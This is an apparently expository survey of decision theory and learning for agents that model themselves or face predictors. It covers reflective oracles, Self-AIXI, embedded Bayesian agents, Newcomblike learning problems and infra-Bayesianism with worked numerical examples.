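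Some small sets have this property. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, discuss Kalai and Lehrer's example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting gives a player a higher payoff in any single round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each policy in the example's set cooperates until a certain round, or until another player defects, and defects from then on. A player who is nearly sure that her opponent will first defect in round 20 may do best to start in round 19, and that policy is also in the set. But the set leaves out almost everything else an opponent might do. The set of all policies is too large for any prior to give each one positive probability.

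Later results suggested that no rich set would work. John Nachbar showed in 1997 that in many repeated games, under fairly mild conditions, a set varied enough for the players to learn from can't also contain their best responses. Ben's trick in matching pennies gives a sense of the difficulty, because his best response to a forecasting method is to do what it fails to forecast.

### Asking about one's own output

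In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced *reflective oracles*, which let programs predict their own behavior without contradiction. In computer science, an oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions no program could answer unaided. Each query to a reflective oracle is a question about whether a given program, run on a given input, produces a given output with probability above a threshold p. That program may make random choices and consult the same oracle.

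Let q be the probability of the output. The oracle answers yes if p is below q and no if p is above q. If p equals q, it may answer at random, with whatever odds make its answers consistent.

Suppose a program shows heads with probability q. It queries an oracle about whether q is above 1/2, then shows tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. If q were above 1/2, the oracle would answer yes and the program would always show tails, making q zero. If q were below 1/2, the oracle would answer no and the program would always show heads, making q one. So q must be 1/2, which means the oracle must answer yes half the time. It is allowed to randomize here because q exactly equals the threshold.

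A program can query a reflective oracle about whether its own output is more likely to be heads than tails, then output heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. Three ways of answering are consistent. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs heads, so the answer is correct. Always answering no is also consistent, because the program then always outputs tails. The oracle can also answer yes or no with equal probability, which makes heads and tails equally likely. Different reflective oracles can therefore give different answers about the same program.

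Some programs can run forever without producing an output, so their output probabilities add up to less than 1. If a program outputs heads with probability 0.3, tails with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever, the oracle can split the missing 0.2 between heads and tails in any way, so it may give heads any probability from 0.3 to 0.5.

The proof that reflective oracles exist is a fixed-point argument. Any candidate oracle determines how often each program gives each output, and these frequencies determine which answers would be correct. A reflective oracle is a candidate whose answers are correct for the frequencies it produces. It may randomise its answer when a probability exactly equals the threshold in the query. This allows Kakutani's theorem to apply, just as an agent's freedom to mix between equally good actions does in the proof that Nash equilibria exist.

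This argument doesn't construct an oracle. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that at least one reflective oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can make a series of guesses that converge on the oracle's answers. Nobody can tell from the guesses when they are close enough, so limit-computability is much weaker than computability.

### Players who share an oracle

Ann can use a reflective oracle to predict Ben's action without running his program. She asks the oracle whether he shows heads with probability above 1/2, then asks about 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, halving the range of possible values with each query. This works even if Ben's program asks the same questions about her.

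The oracle can also choose between actions. Suppose actions α and β have values V(α) and V(β) between 0 and 1. Wyeth and colleagues construct a program that outputs α with probability

½ × (1 + V(α) − V(β)),

and let the player ask whether this probability is above 1/2. She takes α if the answer is yes and β if it is no. She therefore picks the better action if there is one and lets the oracle break exact ties.

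In a single round of matching pennies, let r be the probability that Ben shows heads. Ann's expected payoff is then r for heads and 1 − r for tails, so the constructed program outputs heads with probability r. Ann is effectively asking the oracle whether Ben is more likely to show heads, and if so, she shows heads too. Ben asks the same about her and does the opposite. If Ann were more likely to show heads, Ben would always show tails, but then she would too. The only consistent solution is for both to show heads with probability 1/2, which is the game's Nash equilibrium. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers at the threshold, since neither program tosses a coin of its own.

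The same method yields a large set of policies with a grain of truth. The set contains every policy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out, including those that an ordinary program can. Since these programs can be listed, a prior can give each policy positive weight. Wyeth and colleagues show that a program with the oracle can also compute forecasts from such a prior and a best response to those forecasts, so the set contains at least one best response. That response may have to let the oracle break ties, because the deterministic best responses can lie outside the set. Allowing the oracle to break ties is how the method avoids the earlier impossibility results.

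Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein announced a solution to the grain-of-truth problem in 2016. According to Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, that paper neither formulated Kalai and Lehrer's problem fully correctly nor proved a solution to it. It concentrated on agents that don't know which game they are playing. Wyeth and colleagues' paper specifies the set of policies and proves that Bayesian players with these priors end up close to an approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable repeated game whose payoffs they know.

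Bayesian players may never learn an unknown game because they may believe that exploring is too dangerous. For that case, the paper uses *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the real one. Some limit-computable policies of this kind work in every computable game, in the sense that for any positive margin, the probability that each player is within that margin of a best response approaches 1.

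These players can predict one another partly because they all consult the same oracle. In a game with several equilibria, different oracles could lead to different ones, just as they could give different answers about the program that does whatever its oracle reports as more likely. Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that Nash equilibria arise naturally to the extent that giving all the players a common oracle is natural.

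### An agent with beliefs about its own policy

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a theoretical agent that considers every environment a program can simulate. It gives simpler environments more weight and plans as well as possible for the weighted mixture. No program can carry out AIXI's policy, so AIXI doesn't consider environments that contain another AIXI agent.

Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed a variant called *Self-AIXI* in 2023. It has two sets of beliefs, one about its environment and one, its self-model, about which policy it is following. It works out what each possible next action would lead to if it then behaved as its self-model predicts, and takes the best one, rather than planning its whole future. The self-model learns from these choices and comes to predict similar improvements. If the agent plans k steps ahead, then once its self-model has learned to predict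 that planning, planning another k steps on top of it is roughly as good as planning 2k steps ahead.

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI eventually acts like AIXI, but they assumed, without proof, that the policy Self-AIXI follows is among the ones it considers. This is the grain-of-truth problem, with the agent as its own opponent. A shared reflective oracle solves it. The candidate policies are all those that a program with access to the oracle can carry out. Self-AIXI can use the same oracle to estimate what its self-model predicts and to compare its next actions, so such a program can carry out its policy too, which makes that policy one of the candidates. Wyeth and colleagues and Meulemans and colleagues both use this solution.

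An agent can mispredict its own actions even when the true policy is on the list. In a hypothetical case, an agent can take $1 each day or walk into a second room, where pressing a button pays $3. Its self-model gives only a 20 per cent chance that it would press the button, so if it plans one step at a time, it values walking in at $0.60 and takes the $1. If it went in, it would see that pressing was best and press the button, but it never goes in, so it never corrects that estimate. Planning two steps ahead would avoid the mistake. The proofs that such agents eventually plan well therefore need further assumptions about what the agents believe about situations they never reach.

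### Universes that contain the agent

Self-AIXI learns about its policy from its actions and about its environment from its observations, so its actions give it no new evidence about what the environment is like. Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation with *embedded Bayesian agents*, which have beliefs about *universes*. A universe λ assigns a probability to every possible history of actions and observations, including any rewards, so it describes the agent and its surroundings together.

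The agent gives each universe a weight w(λ), and its forecast for a history h is the weighted average

ρ(h) = Σ w(λ) × λ(h).

This forecast has two factors. The self-model, ρ(a | h), is the probability that the agent takes action a after history h. The environment model, ρ(o | h, a), is the probability of observation o after that action. Whenever the agent acts or observes something, it multiplies each universe's weight by the probability of that event in that universe, then rescales the weights. An action can therefore change what the agent expects from its environment.

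To choose a policy, the agent replaces its self-model with a candidate policy π, keeps its environment model, and calculates the expected reward. The policy with the highest expected reward after every history is the *embedded best response*. An agent that plans its whole future this way doesn't use its self-model to choose, but one that plans only a few steps ahead uses it to predict its later actions.

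If ρ gives an action probability zero, the environment model is undefined after that action. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require every history to have positive probability under ρ, a condition they call a *grain of uncertainty*. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet it. Everitt and colleagues had imposed a similar condition ten years earlier, and noted that the agent's model then gives some probability to actions that its deterministic policy would not take.

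Let υ be the true universe, which combines the real environment with the policy the agent actually follows. The prior *dominates* υ if there is a constant C greater than zero such that

ρ(h) ≥ C × υ(h)

for every history h. It does so whenever υ is one of the universes with positive weight. Under this condition, the agent's forecast of the whole future becomes as close as one likes to the true probabilities, except in a set of histories with total probability zero. The forecast covers the agent's own actions, so its self-model converges to its actual policy.

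The agent's forecasts converge even if the world changes, for example because other agents are learning too. Their total expected error is also limited. If the true universe has a prior weight of 1/1,000, the forecasts lose at most about 10 bits of accuracy over the agent's lifetime compared with the true probabilities.

But dominance is harder to secure here than in ordinary Bayesian learning, where the environment doesn't depend on the learner's prior. Changing the agent's prior may change its best response, and therefore the true universe. So the agent needs a prior that dominates a universe that depends partly on that prior.

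Meulemans and colleagues describe a related agent by Wyeth and Hutter that forecasts actions and observations together but considers only universes that ordinary programs can generate. The agent's own behaviour lies outside that class, and Wyeth and Hutter showed that it fails to learn from some sequences constructed to defeat it. To solve this problem, Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles. They also propose an alternative, the *Reflective Universal Inductor*, a forecasting method that can consider universes whose inhabitants use the same method, and they prove that such a method exists.

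### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. An embedded agent certain that its opponent is a copy expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. An agent that treats its opponent's choice as fixed expects defecting to give it 1 more than cooperating, whatever that choice is, so it defects.

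A less certain agent may still cooperate. Suppose it gives these weights to four universes:

| Agent | Opponent | Weight | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 0.4 | 2 |
| cooperates | defects | 0.1 | 0 |
| defects | cooperates | 0.1 | 3 |
| defects | defects | 0.4 | 1 |

The agent's self-model gives it a 50% chance of cooperating. If it updates on cooperating, the probability that its opponent also cooperates rises to 0.8, so cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If it updates on defecting, that probability falls to 0.2, so defecting is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, and the agent therefore cooperates. With these payoffs, cooperating is better if the probability that the opponent cooperates is more than 50 percentage points higher when the agent cooperates than when it defects.

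A CDT agent with the same weights would *intervene* on its action in the calculation, updating on its observations but not on its own choice. The opponent's chance of cooperating would stay at 0.5, so cooperating would be worth 1 and defecting would be worth 2.

Meulemans and colleagues call the link between the agent's policy and its environment *structural similarity*. They measure it by how much more weight a universe has than it would if the agent's beliefs about its policy and environment were independent. In the table, each matching universe has a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.25. If one of these universes is true, the higher weight also lowers the limit on how much accuracy the agent can lose from 2 bits to about 1.3. If the two players differ, the limit rises to about 3.3 bits.

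They argue that such links follow from preferring simple explanations. A universe with two copies of an agent has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the agent's program has to be included only once. They prove that a prior weighted by the length of the shortest description always links the agent's policy to its environment. Forecasts based on linked beliefs are also no worse on average than forecasts based on independent ones, but this average is calculated using the linked prior itself. An agent that holds linked beliefs should therefore expect them to help, but they may not help in the real world.

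### Equilibria with linked beliefs

Nash equilibrium doesn't allow a player to treat her current action as evidence about what others are simultaneously doing. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. In its approximate version, each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own forecast ρ, and the probability ρ assigns to any event is within ε of the true probability. An *embedded equilibrium* is the objective counterpart, in which behaviour is stable and optimal given the similarities that actually exist.

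Embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth provably reach approximate subjective embedded equilibria in repeated games. Proving that they converge to embedded equilibria requires further conditions. In more general environments, where each agent sees only part of what happens, the result is for a version of the equilibrium in which the agents' private histories may also be correlated.

The difference between the two kinds of equilibrium matters because an agent can forecast accurately and still be wrong about what would follow from actions it doesn't take. Suppose two agents always cooperate, but each gives itself only a 99 per cent chance of cooperating and expects its opponent to match its action. Each then assigns probability 0.99 to mutual cooperation and 0.01 to mutual defection, which is within 0.01 of the truth. If an agent instead expected its opponent to cooperate even when the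 agent itself defected, its forecast would be just as accurate, but it would expect to get 3 from defecting instead of 1.

If the agents are copies, their belief that they will match is right. If they are strangers who care only about the current round but wrongly believe they are alike, they also cooperate every time, and their experience never contradicts this belief. Either could get 3 by defecting once, but neither tries it. Their cooperation is a subjective embedded equilibrium, but it isn't optimal given that they aren't similar. It lasts for the same reason a self-confirming equilibrium does.

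Knowing the payoffs rules out some of these mistakes. Kalai and Lehrer studied repeated games between ordinary Bayesian players, who don't treat their own actions as evidence about others. They showed that if nothing the players observe contradicts their beliefs, their play also occurs in some Nash equilibrium. This doesn't hold if players must learn the rewards, because an agent may wrongly believe that any change of policy would be disastrous and never test that belief.

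### When one's own action is misleading evidence

An embedded agent follows EDT because it updates on its own action, so it has EDT's difficulty with the problem of the parasite and the kitten. In the version by Everitt and colleagues, half of all agents are infected, and 80 per cent of infected agents pet the kitten, compared with 20 per cent of healthy ones. Infection has a utility of −10 and petting has a utility of 1. An EDT agent values petting at −7 and abstaining at −2, so it abstains. A CDT agent values them at −4 and −5, so it pets the kitten.

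These figures give "infected and pets" and "healthy and abstains" a probability of 0.4 each and the two other combinations 0.1 each, the same weights as in the prisoner's dilemma above. An embedded agent's forecast ρ records the link between its action and its environment, but an embedded best response doesn't distinguish an opponent who reasons as the agent does from a parasite that affects the agent's tastes. If the agent abstains every time, its self-model will correctly predict this, and the agent will never observe what happens when it pets a kitten.

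Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for building on EDT: it allows new kinds of cooperation, and it suits trained models that estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily represent interventions. The first reason is strong when the agents really are alike. The second makes EDT convenient but doesn't show that it leads to better choices. Everitt and colleagues concluded that neither EDT nor CDT was the final answer, because CDT does badly in Newcomb's problem and EDT does badly in the kitten example.

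### The next action or the whole policy

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent that acts repeatedly can apply EDT. Under *action-evidential* choice, the agent forecasts each observation from the history so far and its next action. Under *policy-evidential* choice, it also treats its plans for later as evidence, including plans for how to respond to observations that may never come. CDT has only one version, because an agent that intervenes on its actions gets no evidence from them. Embedded best responses are action-evidential.

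Suppose an agent in the kitten case can first pay 4 to see a doctor, who will remove any parasite. Everitt and colleagues say that an action-evidential agent sees the doctor, because it won't count abstaining as evidence of health until it meets a kitten. A policy-evidential agent already knows that it would abstain, takes this as a sign that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. In their model, a kitten appears to every healthy agent who skips the doctor but to only 20 per cent of infected agents who do. They put the value of skipping the doctor at about −4.3 for the action-evidential agent and −3.5 for the policy-evidential one.

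The second figure depends on an irrelevant detail. In the calculation, an agent that meets no kitten still makes a second choice, which has no consequences and matches its plan half the time. Agents that meet no kitten are all infected, so counting this choice halves the weight of that branch and makes the agent seem less likely to be infected. Without this choice, the value of skipping the doctor falls to about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent sees the doctor too. The informal argument may still be right, but the formula doesn't reliably capture it.

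Their version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing is more robust. With a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time and, for CDT, even odds that the box is full, the plans have these values:

| Plan | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| look, take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| look, take both | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
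| don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

A policy-evidential agent would be willing to look if it could then take one box, but it can predict that it will take both once it has seen the contents, as it does when the boxes are transparent. Both kinds of EDT agent therefore refuse to look, and the action-evidential one would pay up to $489,000 to avoid seeing inside. A UDT agent with the same beliefs has no reason to avoid looking, because it will take one box whatever it sees.

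## Learning when the environment responds to the policy

The agents in the previous section forecast their own actions using explicit models of the world. Many learning programs have no such model. They estimate the reward from each action, mostly take the action with the highest estimate, and revise the estimates as rewards come in. When rewards depend on the policy, each revision changes the policy, which changes the reward from each action.

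### What a value-based learner can settle on

Bell and colleagues study these learners in Newcomblike decision processes, where transitions and rewards may depend on the agent's whole policy. They assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that later rewards count for less.

An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that doesn't randomise. In a Newcomblike process, the agent may have to randomise to do best, as in Death in Damascus, and the best policy may depend on the starting state. If transitions and rewards are continuous in the policy, a best policy exists, because a continuous function on a compact set has a maximum. Most of Bell and colleagues' examples have only one state, so the agent faces the same choice repeatedly.

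A *value-based* learner stores a number Q(a) for each action a, its estimate of what a is worth under its current policy. (With several states, it stores one for each pair of state and action.) In a one-state problem where only the immediate reward counts, the usual update rule is

new Q(a) = old Q(a) + η × (reward − old Q(a)),

where the learning rate η sets how far one reward moves the estimate. An *ε-greedy* agent takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and otherwise tries another at random. A *softmax* agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/β). At a high "temperature" β, it chooses almost evenly, and as β falls it increasingly favours the action with the highest estimate. Both ε and β normally shrink towards zero as the agent learns.

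Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent's policy converges, the limit must be ratifiable in every state that the agent visits infinitely often. Their theorem has two conditions:

- The agent is greedy in the limit. For any positive margin, the probability that it takes an action whose estimate falls short of the best by more than that margin approaches zero.
- Its estimates are accurate in the limit. If its policy converges to π, the estimates converge to the true values of the actions under π.

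To see why, suppose the policy converges to π, and π takes action a with positive probability even though action b is worth more under π. The estimates approach the true values, so Q(b) eventually stays above Q(a) by a fixed margin. The probability that a greedy agent takes action a then approaches zero, which contradicts the assumption.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, a learner that meets the two conditions can therefore only converge to taking both boxes, although always taking one would earn twice as much. Its estimates for the two actions eventually become correct, but it does badly because it compares actions under its current policy rather than comparing policies.

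Accurate estimates require the agent to keep experimenting. Q-learning and two other common methods satisfy the accuracy condition in continuous processes if the agent keeps a separate estimate for each state and action, tries every action infinitely often and uses suitable learning rates. If the estimates are accurate only for actions the agent keeps taking, the policy it converges to is only guaranteed to be weakly ratifiable. An agent that stops experimenting early might therefore settle on taking one box by luck.

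This difficulty arises only if the predictor also responds to the policy. Bell and colleagues point out that an ordinary Markov decision process can describe the task if the predictor forecasts each action with a fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. At 90 per cent accuracy, taking one box would pay 9 on average in their units and taking both would pay 6, so a value-based learner could discover that taking one box is better.

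### Learners that never settle

An ε-greedy agent cannot converge in Death in Damascus if it keeps experimenting. The only ratifiable policy chooses each city with probability 1/2, but the agent always chooses one city with probability 1 − ε. When it mostly stays in Damascus, Death waits there, so the agent's estimate of Damascus's value falls and it starts fleeing to Aleppo, where the same thing happens.

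The agent may still spend half its time in each city over the long run, but Death responds to its current policy, not its long-run average. As ε shrinks, the current policy overwhelmingly favours one city, so the agent's average reward approaches 0, compared with 5 for a policy that chooses each city with probability 1/2.

For agents like this in one-state problems, Bell and colleagues prove several conditions on the long-run frequencies of actions. All actions whose frequencies stay positive must be equally good when each is the only action the agent takes. If there are several such actions, each must also have an alternative that looks at least as good while the agent is mostly taking that action. Otherwise, the agent could keep taking the same action forever.

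In the asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, always fleeing earns 5 and always staying earns 0, so the agent can't keep spending a positive share of its time on each. Suppose the agent estimates each action's value by averaging its past rewards. While it mostly flees, each experimental stay in Damascus earns about 10, because Death is in Aleppo. When these rewards push its estimate for Damascus above 5, it starts staying there deliberately and earns almost nothing. About one deliberate stay for each experimental one brings the average back down to 5. As experiments become rarer, the agent flees nearly all the time and averages about 5, while the ratifiable policy would earn 6.67. Its policy never converges, because it keeps switching briefly to deliberate stays in Damascus.

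A softmax agent can approach even odds, but Bell and colleagues constructed the *Repellor Problem* to show that it can fail as well. The agent takes actions 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities x₁, x₂ and x₃. Each action's expected reward is the probability of the next action in the cycle, with action 1 following action 3. If all three probabilities are at least 1/4, action i also earns

4 × 13³ × xᵢ × (x₁ − ¼)(x₂ − ¼)(x₃ − ¼).

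The only ratifiable policy is to take each action a third of the time. But if the probabilities are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the rewards are about 2.05, 2.00 and 2.01. The action the agent slightly favours has the highest reward, so the agent learns to favour it more. Learning therefore moves the agent away from the ratifiable policy, just as Bob's confidence moves away from 1/2 before his leap.

Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax agent almost surely doesn't converge in this problem if its temperature falls to zero, it tries every action infinitely often, and it uses the same learning rate for all actions. The proof also covers any other agent that meets the last two conditions and responds increasingly sharply to differences between its estimates. It assumes that rewards vary randomly in a way that prevents two estimates from ever being exactly equal.

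Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors may be a more natural example. The opponent chooses each option with the same probability as the agent, and the agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. The only ratifiable policy is again to choose each option a third of the time. That policy averages −3, the lowest of any policy. Always choosing rock would average 0 because every game would be a draw, but paper would win every time against an opponent that always chooses rock. A learner that has settled on rock therefore moves to paper, then scissors, then back to rock.

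Bell and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that softmax agents with slowly falling temperatures don't converge in this game. Five simulated runs with a temperature of 1/log t at step t support the conjecture. They also believe, also without proof, that even the long-run action frequencies of an ε-greedy agent fail to converge. In five runs with ε = 0.01, the share of rounds in which the agent chose rock kept rising and falling, and the swings became longer. This makes sense because the agent's estimates were averages of all past rewards, and the more rewards an average includes, the more new ones it takes to change it.

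### How fast the temperature falls

Softmax agents converge in many problems if their temperature falls slowly enough. Bell and colleagues tested this in the asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, where the ratifiable policy of fleeing two-thirds of the time is also the best policy. In the original version, convergence would have been harder to recognise, since an agent might choose evenly just because its temperature was still high.

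The simulations used a temperature of n⁻ᶜ at step n, so a larger exponent c means faster cooling. There were 20,000 runs for every c that was a multiple of 0.025, and 510,000 for each multiple of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55. A run counted as converged if the agent's estimate for fleeing was at least 5.5 after 5,000 steps. This threshold is between 5, the value of fleeing if the agent always flees, and 6.67, its value under the ratifiable policy.

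The agent converged reliably when cooling was slow enough. An agent that cools too fast can get stuck fleeing every time, because it hardly ever returns to Damascus to correct a low estimate from its early visits. The proportion of runs that converged has a kink at c = 0.5 when plotted against c. The kink kept appearing in graphs of this kind, and the researchers don't believe it is an artefact.

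Game theorists had found similar behaviour in *fictitious play*, where each player best responds to the others' past behaviour. If play converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium, but Shapley showed in 1964 that it may not converge. A Newcomblike environment is more general than an opponent in a game, because it need not respond rationally. For example, drivers who bully a timid car may misjudge the risk of a crash.

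A learner could avoid these failures by estimating the value of whole policies. Earlier work that Bell and colleagues cite usually shows that such a learner converges to the policy that EDT ranks highest among those the learner considers. In Newcomb's problem, that policy is to take one box. But there are far more policies than actions, and Bell and colleagues leave open how practical this approach is.

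### Planning for the worst environment

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning and choice for agents whose models can't fully describe the world. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Kosoy argues that any agent facing a predictor has this limitation. If the agent could fully predict the predictor, it could work out what the predictor expects and do the opposite. Reflective oracles are hypothetical devices that avoid this contradiction, while infra-Bayesianism avoids it by allowing hypotheses to be incomplete.

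In the simplest case, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions. It might give an event a probability between 0.3 and 0.45, without favouring any number in that range. For an endless sequence of bits, it might specify that every second bit is zero and leave the others unspecified, even if no program could predict them. The agent can have a prior over several such hypotheses and learn which ones hold, as a Bayesian does. Within each hypothesis, it evaluates a policy by its lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set. If the agent has only one hypothesis, it chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward is highest.

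To describe a predictor in these terms, one can replace the single policy-dependent environment with a set of ordinary environments, each with a fixed prediction. Newcomb's problem becomes a set of two environments, one where the opaque box is full and one where it is empty. An agent that considers only the worst case would take both boxes, because taking only the opaque box could leave it with nothing, even though that happens only if the prediction is wrong.

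The *Nirvana trick* rules out that case by giving the agent an unlimited reward whenever it does something that contradicts the built-in prediction:

| Policy | Predicted to take one | Predicted to take both | Worst case without the trick | Worst case with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take one | $1,000,000 | $0 (prediction wrong) | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| take both | $1,001,000 (prediction wrong) | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

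With the trick, the agent takes one box. It never receives the unlimited reward, which serves only to prevent an environment with a wrong prediction from being the worst case. The agent therefore judges each policy by the environment that predicts it correctly. This is the forecasting half of the consistency condition. The agent then picks the best policy, as UDT does. The predictions built into the environments must be definite, because no single action can contradict a prediction of even odds.

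The agent also needs an update rule that doesn't make it abandon a good policy. Kosoy tells Filan that updating every distribution in the set separately can make an agent inconsistent over time. In Dai's coin problem, $100 is at stake on heads and $10,000 on tails. An agent that completely discards the tails outcome after seeing heads refuses to pay, as CDT and EDT agents do.

Under the infra-Bayesian rule, the agent still counts the value of the branch it has ruled out, as a fixed amount. In the environment that predicts payment, tails contributes 1/2 × $10,000 = $5,000 and paying on heads contributes −$50, totaling $4,950. In the environment that predicts refusal, paying contradicts the prediction and earns the unlimited reward, so the worst case for paying is $4,950. The worst case for refusing is $0, so the agent pays, as it would have planned to before the toss.

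### Wrong predictions that never come to light

The Nirvana trick works only if the agent has some chance of contradicting a wrong prediction. In transparent Newcomb's problem with Drescher's rule, the agent may have no such chance. The predictor fills the large box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take one box on seeing it full. If the predictor wrongly predicts that the agent would take both, it leaves the large box empty, and the agent can't show what it would have done had the box been full.

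| Policy (if full / if empty) | Predicted to take one from a full box | Predicted to take both from a full box | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| one / both | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| both / both | unlimited | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| one / one | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| both / one | unlimited | $0 | $0 |

The policy in the top row would earn $1,000,000 from an accurate predictor, but its worst case is only $1,000, the same as for always taking both, so the agent has no reason to prefer it. The same difficulty arises in Parfit's Hitchhiker. If the driver wrongly expects the man to refuse to pay, she leaves him to die in the desert, and he never gets the chance to show that he would have paid.

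If the predictor asks what the agent would do on seeing the large box empty, the trick works even when the predictor is perfect. The best policy is to take only the large box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. If the predictor wrongly expects this agent to take both boxes on seeing the large one empty, it leaves that box empty, and the agent contradicts the prediction by taking only one. The agent's worst case is therefore $1,001,000. Perfect prediction causes trouble when the agent must give something up in a good situation for that situation to arise, but not when it gives something up in a bad situation to prevent that situation.

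*Pseudocausality* separates these cases. In a pseudocausal problem, what the agent would do in a situation that has no chance of arising can't affect what happens. More precisely, if a distribution over histories is possible under policy π, and policy π′ differs from π only in situations that have probability zero in that distribution, then the distribution is also possible under π′.

Drescher's rule violates pseudocausality. An agent that always takes both boxes is certain to see an empty box and get $1,000. A second agent takes one box if it sees a full box and both if it sees an empty one. The two agents differ only in what they do when the box is full, which the first agent has no chance of seeing. If pseudocausality held, the second agent could also end up with $1,000, but an accurate predictor gives it the million.

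A small chance that the box is full regardless of the prediction solves the problem. Suppose it is 1 per cent. In an environment where the prediction is wrong, an agent that takes only one box when the box is full now has a 1 per cent chance of contradicting the prediction. Doing so earns an unlimited reward, so the agent's expected reward in that environment is unlimited, and its worst case rises to $1,000,000. An agent that always takes both boxes has a worst case of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Any smaller nonzero chance would also work.

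A finite reward for contradicting the prediction must be large if the chance of doing so is small. With a 1 per cent chance, a reward of just over $1,001,000 is enough to make the agent prefer taking one from a full box. The reward must be at least $99,901,000 for that policy's worst case to reach its true value of $1,000,000.

One defence of this limit is that a learning agent should give up a hypothesis when it sees something the hypothesis rules out. If an agent's account of the predictor implies that the box will be empty, and the agent then sees that it is full, it has reason to doubt the whole account. Under UDT, the agent would still follow a policy chosen under that account. The defence is persuasive for an agent that has to learn how the predictor works, but less so for one that already knows the predictor's rule.

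### Where the unlimited reward comes from

The Nirvana trick can look ad hoc because it adds an unlimited reward to certain cases only so that the agent will ignore them, when one could simply have removed those cases. On this objection, the agent takes one box because someone built accurate prediction into the problem, and the theory contributes nothing to the solution.

In a later version of infra-Bayesianism, the reward follows from a general rule for updating. To evaluate a policy, the agent starts with a set of distributions over whole histories, including its own actions, and updates on the event that the history is one the policy could produce. It must also assign a value to the histories this excludes. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and two distributions give the event probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, both with an expected utility of 0.5 given the event. If excluded histories count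 as 0, the totals are 0.1 and 0.4, so the worst case comes from the distribution that considered the event unlikely. If they count as 1, the totals are 0.9 and 0.6, so the worst case comes from the one that predicted the event better.

It therefore makes sense to give excluded histories the highest possible utility. If utilities have no upper limit, excluding a history is the same as giving it infinite utility, which matches the convention that the minimum of an empty set is infinity.

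When an agent is too sure of what it will do, this rule can make it choose an action merely because it thought that action unlikely. In a variant of Soares's cosmic-ray case, going left is worth 0.4, going right is worth 0.5, and the outcome is worth 0 if a ray reverses the agent's choice. Suppose the agent's only distribution gives a 99.9 per cent chance that it goes left unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance that a ray sends it right. Going left is then worth 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.4006, while going right is worth 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 × 1 = 0.999, so the agent goes right.

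An infra-Bayesian agent can avoid this by leaving its own choice open. Suppose it adds a second distribution, in which it almost certainly goes right unharmed and a ray sends it left 0.1 per cent of the time. The worst cases are now 0.4006 for left and 0.5005 for right, so it goes right for a good reason. An embedded Bayesian agent has a single forecast of its own actions, which an infra-Bayesian agent should avoid.

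The derivation answers the objection that the reward is arbitrary, but it also confirms that the trick only removes inconsistent cases. Someone must still supply environments that describe the predictor correctly. Defenders say the theory matters mainly for learning, since an infra-Bayesian agent could learn from repeated play that it faces a predictor and converge to the best policy in pseudocausal problems. That would improve on the value-based learners, but it requires a practical algorithm.

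### A first implementation

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a small infra-Bayesian agent built for one-state problems. The agent represents each hypothesis as a finite list of pairs, each containing a scaled probability distribution and a fixed amount for the value of branches that observation has ruled out. It calculates the worst case for each policy on a grid, draws an action from the policy whose worst case is best, and updates the pairs. When given a single pair, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four test problems.

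Their version of Newcomb's problem has $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. If the agent takes one box with probability p, a predictor with accuracy r predicts one box with probability (2r − 1)p + (1 − r). Raising p from 0 to 1 changes the average payoff by 20r − 11 dollars, so taking one box is best when r is above 0.55. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes, the program consistently chose the best policy. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach finds the best policies in both versions of Death in Damascus and in the coordination game.

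The researchers gave the program the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn, and these experiments mainly checked a calculation. They didn't test the Nirvana trick either, because the program evaluated each policy using the prediction that the policy brings about. The researchers discuss CDT and EDT but don't simulate them, and they acknowledge that an EDT agent would also take one box.

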